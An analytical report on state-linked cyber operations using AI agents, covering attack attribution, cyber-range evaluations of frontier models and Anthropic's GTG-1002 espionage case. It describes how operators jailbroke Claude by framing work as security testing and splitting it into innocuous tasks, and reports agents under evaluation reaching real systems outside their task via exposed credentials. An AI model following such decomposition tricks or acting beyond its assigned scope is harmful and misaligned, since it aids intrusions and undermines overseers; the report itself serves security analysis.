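# State-sponsored cyber operations using AI agents: capability, attribution and the reliability of reported attacks

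## State hacking, AI agents and what a report of an attack claims

In a state-sponsored cyber operation, a state, or people it directs, pays or controls, gain unauthorised access to a computer system (an intrusion) or run a covert campaign to influence opinion. Governments have run such operations for decades. Since about 2025, some of the groups involved have also used AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to choose and carry out successive steps towards a goal. Reports of these operations came out every week or two in the autumn of 2026, and most readers cannot check them.

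A typical report of an attack is The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). It repeats findings that the American security firm CrowdStrike had published a day earlier in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group. ARTEX is an open-source agent framework, software that gives one or more agents their tools, memory and division of work. It is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to look for ways into its own systems.

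The headline reads like a single fact, but a report of this kind makes four claims:

- an intrusion happened;
- it had the stated effect;
- an AI agent did a stated share of the work;
- a named state was behind it.

The figure of 200 doesn't establish any of these, because it counts the organisations the group targeted. The Hacker News reported that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at nine of them and password attempts at another 12 or more. There may be other victims that CrowdStrike couldn't see, but the confirmed intrusions are fewer than one in twenty of the targets. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) similarly reports that a different China-linked group targeted hundreds of organisations but gained privileged access to only some.

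The group was spying, so the effect of its attack is whatever information it took, and only the victims could say how valuable that was. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), a short piece on a minor site, notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news site BleepingComputer's account of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

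The evidence on AI is much better. The attackers' control server intermittently exposed its contents, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work, which are about as direct a record as an outsider can get.

Those transcripts don't establish who employed the operators. The Hacker News quotes CrowdStrike describing a China-based "targeted intrusion adversary" but itself writes "state-sponsored", which is a stronger claim because a group can be based in a country without being directed or funded by its government. The use of ARTEX doesn't identify an employer either. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* links the software to both espionage and financially motivated campaigns, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a data theft by perpetrators the firm could not identify.

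### Cases where the claims come apart

On 12 October 2026 attackers took remote control of the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets. ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours and that one chain, Intermarché, put its losses in the tens of millions of euros. The intrusion and its effect are undisputed, but Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear evidence linking the attacks to AI or automation.

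Identifying the state responsible took longer. In early November a second wave hit shops in Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg, Ireland and Estonia. A former FBI cyber official told Sabin that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect", while others suggested Iran. Kitson (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*, that the Kremlin had called the accusations ridiculous. Three days later France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the October attack. That doesn't clear Russia of the November wave, which no government had officially attributed to Iran when Cluley (2026) wrote about the French announcement the next day in *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France*. The two waves need to be attributed separately, because the same state may not be responsible for both.

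A successful intrusion can also have a smaller effect than it sounds, or a larger one than first reported. In December 2025 attackers broke into Polish energy companies, destroyed data and cut operators off from their equipment, but the renewable plants kept producing power, according to the notice *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. Months later, the *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, added a second heat and power plant, serving about 50,000 residents, where the attack had shut down a steam turbine. CERT Polska had left that plant out of its January report because the analysis took more than three months.

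In other cases, the use of AI is well documented but the attack has not been linked to a state. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers ran the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The analysts inferred the hackers' language from comments in the code and did not name a group or government. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attacker who was after money. Analysts have often treated scale and polish as a hint that a state was involved. In September, Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported Google's warning that AI now gives poorly resourced attackers the reach of a state. If Google is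 right, scale and polish are weaker evidence of state involvement than they were.

### What states want, and whom they use

Espionage is the most familiar aim of state-sponsored cyber operations. Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries on several continents, US semiconductor and defence organisations, and telecommunications providers. Disruption is rarer. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the incident as the first attack on Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive aim. Theft of money is mainly a North Korean aim. Hackers working for Pyongyang took a record sum from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, during a week in which Sabin counted $6.3 billion in crypto heists.

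The last aim is influence, which attackers often pursue alongside one of the others. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Iran values such attacks largely for their symbolism and for the pressure they put on a tired public. On that view, news coverage of a spoiled freezer matters more than the lost food.

A state's own services do some of this work. On 13 July 2026 France and the European Union formally blamed the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's security service, for the activity described in *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set* (2026), by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Other states divide the work among several groups. CSIS describes Iran as using state bodies, private companies, commercial tools and proxies. The proxies include activists and criminals, and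 Iran uses them partly so that it can deny involvement.

A government that merely tolerates a criminal gang isn't sponsoring it in the sense defined above, so "state-linked" is the safer term until someone shows that the government directs, pays or controls the gang. ANSSI (2026) observed that state-sponsored and criminal actors were becoming harder to tell apart during 2025, with specialised groups sharing tools and methods.

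A persona is a public name, often presented as an activist group, under which someone claims an operation. Cluley reports that the Revolutionary Guard unit France blames for the October attack has used at least three: CyberAv3ngers, Soldiers of Solomon and Cyber Isnaad Front. Even careful readers can describe the same event differently because of a persona. When data-wiping attacks on Albania's parliament were claimed under the name Homeland Justice, CERT-EU, which defends the EU's institutions, recorded the claimant as a "pro-Iranian hacktivist group", while CSIS lists the hacking of that parliament among Iran's own operations.

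### Agents and degrees of autonomy

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works toward a goal it has been given. It runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command, until it succeeds, fails or runs out of budget. A framework such as ARTEX runs many agents at once, with planner agents dividing the job into tasks and worker agents carrying them out.

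"AI-powered" can therefore mean very different things, and it helps to ask which decisions a person still makes.

| Degree of autonomy | Who chooses the next action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person, who asks the model for help | Writing lures or code, summarising stolen data |
| Tool run by a human | A person, who sets each task for the model to carry out | A tester has an agent probe one website |
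| Agent with human approval at set points | The agent, until it reaches a decision reserved for a person | The September 2025 campaign that Anthropic reported |
| Unattended pipeline | The agent, from finding a flaw to using it | The system in Google's November 2026 report |

Otto notes that until recently Google's trackers mostly saw attackers use AI as an adviser. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, records that in the 2025 campaign the operators reviewed and approved the agent's summary of the collected data before any of the data left the victim's network.

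Real operations don't always fit a single row of the table. Vapor Panda's operator let agents run several intrusions at once and stepped in to steer them, apparently as needed rather than at fixed points, which puts the campaign between the two middle rows. "Unattended" refers only to how an attack runs. Somebody still built the system that Google found, and its configuration file included instructions for a user to enter the access keys for AI services.

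A report that gives a percentage for the AI's share of the work should say what it is counting. An agent may issue thousands of commands while a person makes three or four decisions, so the agent's share will look much larger when measured by commands than by decisions.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually goes through reconnaissance (learning what machines and software the target has), entry, spread through the network, and finally theft or damage.

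Agents seem to save the most labour where the work is repetitive and the result is easy to check, and reconnaissance is the clearest case. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, tried ARTEX and told Sabin that it did what a human tester would do, at a speed and scale no human could match. At the entry stage, agents can draft attack code soon after a vendor publishes a fix, but the drafts are often bad. After two fixes for the web language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, and Google judged most of them nonfunctional and probably AI-generated. Google's researchers also describe a China-linked group that used automated testing tools to spread through a network and gained deep access in as little as 15 minutes. At the theft stage, agents can sort large volumes of data to find what is worth stealing.

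An attacker using AI agents still needs a way in. The tools depend on a weakness to exploit ("It's not magic," Meyers said), and in one Vapor Panda intrusion the operators gave the agent keys that nobody had changed since 2022. Computing also costs money. The planning agents in a single intrusion consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, the fragments of text that AI services count to measure use, and the group paired the Chinese model DeepSeek with a commercial model that requires a subscription. People still choose the targets and decide how to use the stolen material. In CrowdStrike's assessment, the tools let a small team pursue more targets without changing the group's established mission.

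High-grade attacks that damage physical equipment are harder to automate. CSIS estimates that preparing one takes months or longer because the attackers must tailor it closely to its target. For cruder disruption, an attacker may not need an agent if the equipment has security gaps that nobody has examined. An industry adviser whom Sabin interviewed compared the refrigeration attacks with earlier ones on US water systems, where he thought nobody had looked at the security gaps until they made the news.

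### Who reports attacks, and why

Researchers who test AI agents in laboratories can report precisely what a model did on a given network, but not whether a state has used it. Many of them work for the companies that make the models or depend on those companies for access. An impressive result can serve as both an advertisement and a warning, so there is a strong incentive to publish one.

AI companies are the best source on what the AI did in an attack, because they can see the attackers' accounts, including what they typed and when. They see much less of what happened to the victim, and nothing of what attackers do with open-weight models downloaded and run on private machines. Reporting that it caught a spy makes a company look vigilant, and also suggests to customers that its product is good enough for spies to use.

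Security firms instead work with traces on their customers' networks and sometimes, as with Vapor Panda, the attackers' own server. They also sell protection against what they find. CrowdStrike credits the Vapor Panda discovery to its OverWatch threat-hunting team, and it announced an expansion of the OverWatch service the day after publishing the discovery. In its threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) says it tracks more than 290 named adversaries, and that leads triggered by AI agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of leads triggered by humans. A lead is something for an analyst to investigate, and may or may not be an attack. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and a firm that regularly invented intrusions would lose its customers. The interest is more likely to affect which number a firm chooses to headline. Google has both sets of interests, since it sells AI models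 as well as security services.

Victims know best whether someone got in and what broke, but lawsuits and embarrassment give them reasons to keep quiet. Those that do speak may prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service than to admit they never changed a password. National response teams such as CERT Polska can often examine the damaged systems and, as the turbine case shows, will correct their own account. However, they answer to governments, which have their own reasons for naming culprits. On the day France blamed Iran, it summoned the ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions, while the Paris prosecutor opened a formal investigation and cited the attackers' use of Farsi and of internet addresses in Iran. Accused governments have interests too. The Kremlin would presumably have denied the supermarket attacks whether or not it had ordered them, so its denial is weak evidence.

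Attackers also publicise their attacks. An outlet linked to the Iranian unit celebrated the French attack barely a day later, and Cluley considers this perhaps the most telling clue to who did it. Such boasts are much weaker evidence of what an attack achieved. CSIS thinks Iran's open calls to activist hackers serve partly to make its capabilities look greater than they are, and complains that media coverage often helps by treating noisy attacks as sophisticated.

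Journalists can also bring AI into a story that doesn't yet involve it. Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) also asked in its full headline whether AI could make the hacking worse, and in its summary why it "will" get worse with AI. Three days later, Sabin reported that no clear evidence connected the attacks with AI.

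## Controlled tests of what AI agents can do in networks

Laboratory tests are mainly useful for judging an attack report's claim about how much of the work an AI agent did. If no available model can do what the report describes, a person probably did more of the work than reported. The claim is plausible if several models can do that work cheaply, though it may still be false.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has a set at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer Anthropic had given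 only to selected organisations, completed expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time.

AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate how fast models are improving. For each model, it estimates the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It's hard to say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

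### Simulated company networks

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry an attack through to the end. This is a broader test than a puzzle, which tests one skill, because an intrusion takes dozens of steps and a single failure can end it. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in. "Cooling Tower" is built around industrial equipment, and "Zero Energy" is the newest and hardest range AISI has reported on.

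| Reported | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
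| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A count of complete attacks leaves out partial ones. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and an attacker who stalls at step 22 may already have reached something worth stealing. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so they showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment.

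The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easy targets because they have no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also planted a route in The Last Ones for the agent to find. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them.

In Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, AISI added automated defences and did not plant an attack route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The agents received a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)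 describes the two models' success as a rapid advance since April. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The five hours in the title of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the best of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A state could easily afford any of these sums. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, which, as *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out, compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

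The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence that it usually succeeds on this network but weaker evidence that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI tested them without the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions.
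- No security team watched the network or responded, so the runs don't show whether the agents could avoid detection or keep their access.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in AISI's view they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold.

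Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has less to navigate but fewer ways in. The lack of internet access and human guidance also held the models back, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results.

The missing security team matters a great deal for espionage, because spies usually want to stay in a network for months. Other tests give some idea of how well agents avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, gives the model an average of 100 percent on single-skill tests of network attack but only 52 percent on evasion, barely above the 51 percent scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a paper that introduces an open set of ranges, reports that agents entered decoy systems, left warning signals when defences were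 active and performed inconsistently between runs. Its conclusion that leading AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers" looks dated after Zero Energy, at least for networks that nobody is watching. Its findings about decoys and warning signals still stand, because Zero Energy had no one to respond to them.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This finding and the eleven successes on Zero Energy, a range that AISI considers hardened, can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a careful organisation would have. Under OpenAI's policy, one way a model can be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models,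 while Irregular's finding suggests that the rating depends on how hardened the target is.

### Agents and human professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten human professionals with seven AI systems on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Six of the systems were existing agents. The seventh was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own multi-agent framework, which automatically sorts the flaws its agents report.

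The agents were better than professionals at searching methodically and attacking several machines in parallel. They were also cheaper: some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the agents reported more flaws that did not exist, and they struggled with software that has a graphical interface.

The hourly price probably overstates the saving, since somebody has to check the false reports. If a professional paid $60 an hour spent 42 minutes checking each hour of the agent's work, the saving would be gone. For an attacker, each attempt to exploit a flaw that isn't there also gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

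This test had the real machines and clutter that a simulated network lacks, and the participants did not know in advance where the flaws were. But getting noticed doesn't end a penetration tester's operation or cause a diplomatic incident, and testers don't need to stay hidden for months. The study dates from December 2025, before the jump AISI saw in the spring, so the weaknesses it found may have shrunk since.

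### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a new software flaw and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. These two skills can improve at different rates. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on Mythos Preview for each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were level. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons behind this view used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, while others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

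The exploitation benchmarks omit much of a real operation. Several give the model a description of the flaw, so it isn't attacking an unknown target. ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in real software, runs with standard protections switched off. ExploitBench keeps the protections on but covers only 41 flaws, all in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A high score on either shows that a model can write attack code, but not that it can get the code to the right machine undetected.

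No benchmark was hard enough to compare how well the best models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the flaws that organisations had disclosed. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The spike coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to companies that wanted to secure their software. But Anthropic was also giving those companies up to $100 million in usage credits, and they were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

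Users reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the improvement in finding flaws was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That would still be useful to an attacker, since false alarms were one of the weaknesses Lin and colleagues had found in agents six months earlier.

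Models that get much better at exploiting flaws help states even if they don't improve at other skills. A vendor's published fix shows roughly where the flaw was, so an attacker with a model that writes exploits well only has to act before the victims install the update.

### One attempt or the best of many

A test score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Epoch AI's appendix shows that developers count attempts differently. AISI averages the results of single attempts. OpenAI has counted each of its internal ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and Anthropic has used the best of 8 attempts for a test on financial software.

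The difference can be large. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With sixteen attempts, the chance is about 81 percent, so the model would usually pass a range under the 16-attempt rule. The single-attempt rate is better for judging how often an attack will work, while the best result from many attempts is better for judging whether the model can do it at all.

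The 65 percent does not apply to ten attempts on one real target either, because those attempts are not independent. In a laboratory, every run can start on a fresh copy of the network. A real defender who notices the first attempt may change the passwords, fix the vulnerability and watch more closely, which would make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

The attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose one network in ten has a flaw the model can recognise, and the model always breaks into those networks and never into the others. Its success rate on a network picked at random is 10 percent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts on the same network is still 10 percent, because every attempt has the same outcome. But an attacker can learn from a failed attempt and do better on the next, so the formula's result may be too high or too low for a given target.

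It works better for an attacker who tries ten unrelated networks and would be content with any of them. In the example above, ten networks picked at random would again give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Criminals looking for a ransom are often in that position, but a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry isn't. Still, Vapor Panda's list of more than 200 organizations suggests that some espionage groups also pursue many targets.

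### What open-weight models can do

Most of the record-setting models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the developer controls. A state that wants to work unobserved would choose an open-weight model instead, so the gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for state operations than the record.

Leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also couldn't tell whether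 the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long task.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these on the range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, appeared in July. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

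Kimi K3 was further behind at exploitation. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions in FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder set of tasks, although it kept track of a long attack across several systems much better than GLM-5.2 had.

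These scores probably overstate the practical gap. The joint test used versions of the closed American models with their safeguards disabled, which few outsiders can obtain. Kimi K3 is an open model, so anyone can run the version tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for an open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one would match it between March and June 2027. That is a rough guess, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the leaps that closed models have made since the spring.

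### From a test result to a state operation

A test can show that an operation is possible. The tests above don't provide the other evidence an analyst would need to conclude that a state carried one out: that the state had a comparable model without working safeguards, that it chose to use an agent over its existing staff and tools, and that the agent did the work in the case at hand.

Use in real attacks has also lagged behind capability. On 22 September, five months after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its warning covered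 attackers in general, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from states.

The tests are relevant even though the networks were poorly defended, because attackers can look for weak defences, and there are plenty. The NCSC said in the same warning that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a large scale.

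Some of the best support for this reply comes from tests that went wrong, in which agents acted against systems that nobody had set up for them to attack. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while under evaluation, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one such case. AISI had its own incident during an exercise that it describes as 122 runs with seven models. In a small number of those runs, agents with internet access acted against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

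The reply is strongest for an attacker who will accept any target within reach. The Last Ones fairly represents the networks of many small organisations, and Kimi K3 may be good enough to attack them. The reply is weaker for a state that wants to get into one well-guarded ministry, although the ministry may have a careless supplier or, like one of Vapor Panda's victims, keys that nobody has changed for years. Weak defences also help an intruder get in more than they help a spy stay hidden from competent defenders for months. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had no one responding to the agents.

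## What AI companies saw in the accounts of state-linked users

A company that runs a closed model can record what a hacker typed and when, each command the agent asked to run (a tool call), and each result that came back. It also has the internet addresses the requests came from and the customer's payment details.

An AI company sees a victim's network only through what its agent reports back, and it has no record of work that the hackers did by hand or with another model. If an agent writes malware and the hacker copies it elsewhere, the company may never learn whether anyone used it.

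Account details can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The names and payment details behind those keys belonged to other customers. Resellers cause a similar problem. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was probably affiliated with China's army and may not have known that an American model was answering.

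Investigators therefore combine account records with other evidence. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It then identifies who is responsible "where the evidence allows". If a partner supplied the decisive clue, the company may not be free to publish it.

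### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of this kind involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. According to the report, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

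Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

The hackers had built a framework in advance. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that an operator entered a target and clicked a button to start the framework. It then split the attack into small tasks and gave them to several Claude agents. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing, and no single task revealed the overall purpose.

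The agents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, but a person had to approve the attack before it went ahead. Once inside, the agents collected credentials, tested where these worked, copied data and sorted it by likely intelligence value. People also had to authorise the use of stolen credentials to spread through the network, and they made the final decision about what data to take. In its shorter summary, published under the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign.

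The full report includes two worked examples of how the agents and the operator divided the work. In one, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack. In the other, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

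Almost all of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own engineering connected these tools to Claude and tracked progress, so that a campaign could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, the Claude accounts recorded only the first part of the operation.

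### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent

The report's most repeated finding is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It gives two more specific reasons for thinking that the agents worked largely alone:

- At peak times the accounts made several requests per second, which is too fast for a person giving instructions one by one.
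- Claude received far more data than it wrote back, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

Both observations fit an automated operation, but neither shows how much of the automation came from the model's own choices. An ordinary program can also send several requests per second, and the hackers had written a program to manage the agents. The ratio of input to output is good evidence that Claude read a lot of data, but it isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the automation came from Claude's choices.

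The report never defines a unit of tactical work. The agents' share of the time in the two worked examples would be about 95 to 97 percent, assuming short agent times go with short human times and long with long. Their share would be much lower if measured by important decisions. Neither measure includes building the framework, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system.

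Klein also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That is more useful for assessing the threat, because it compares the operation with what the group could have done without AI. But the estimate is Anthropic's, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check it.

Anthropic's main correction was to the AI's speed. The company first wrote in its summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which could be a thousand times slower. The full report gives the slower rate. The error matters because speed was one of the main reasons for inferring that the AI acted autonomously, although several requests per second still supports that inference.

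Descriptions of AI's share of the work also varied, without a formal correction. The full report says AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of tactical operations, while the summary says it carried out that share of "the campaign", which seems to include choosing targets and building the framework. VentureBeat then wrote that the hackers had automated 90 percent of the campaign, omitting the lower end of the range.

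Anthropic's attribution became more cautious. The full report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a confidence level, and the summary adds that the company holds this view "with high confidence". In September 2026, Anthropic attributed the same campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. It did not explain the change, which may reflect a new house style more than new doubts.

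### Objections to the report, and Anthropic's replies

Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report had none and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a hacking specialist who goes by djnn asks which tools the attackers used, what they stole, who is at risk and how a response team would recognise an AI agent, and concludes that the paper "smells like bullshit".

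Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that, in practice, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

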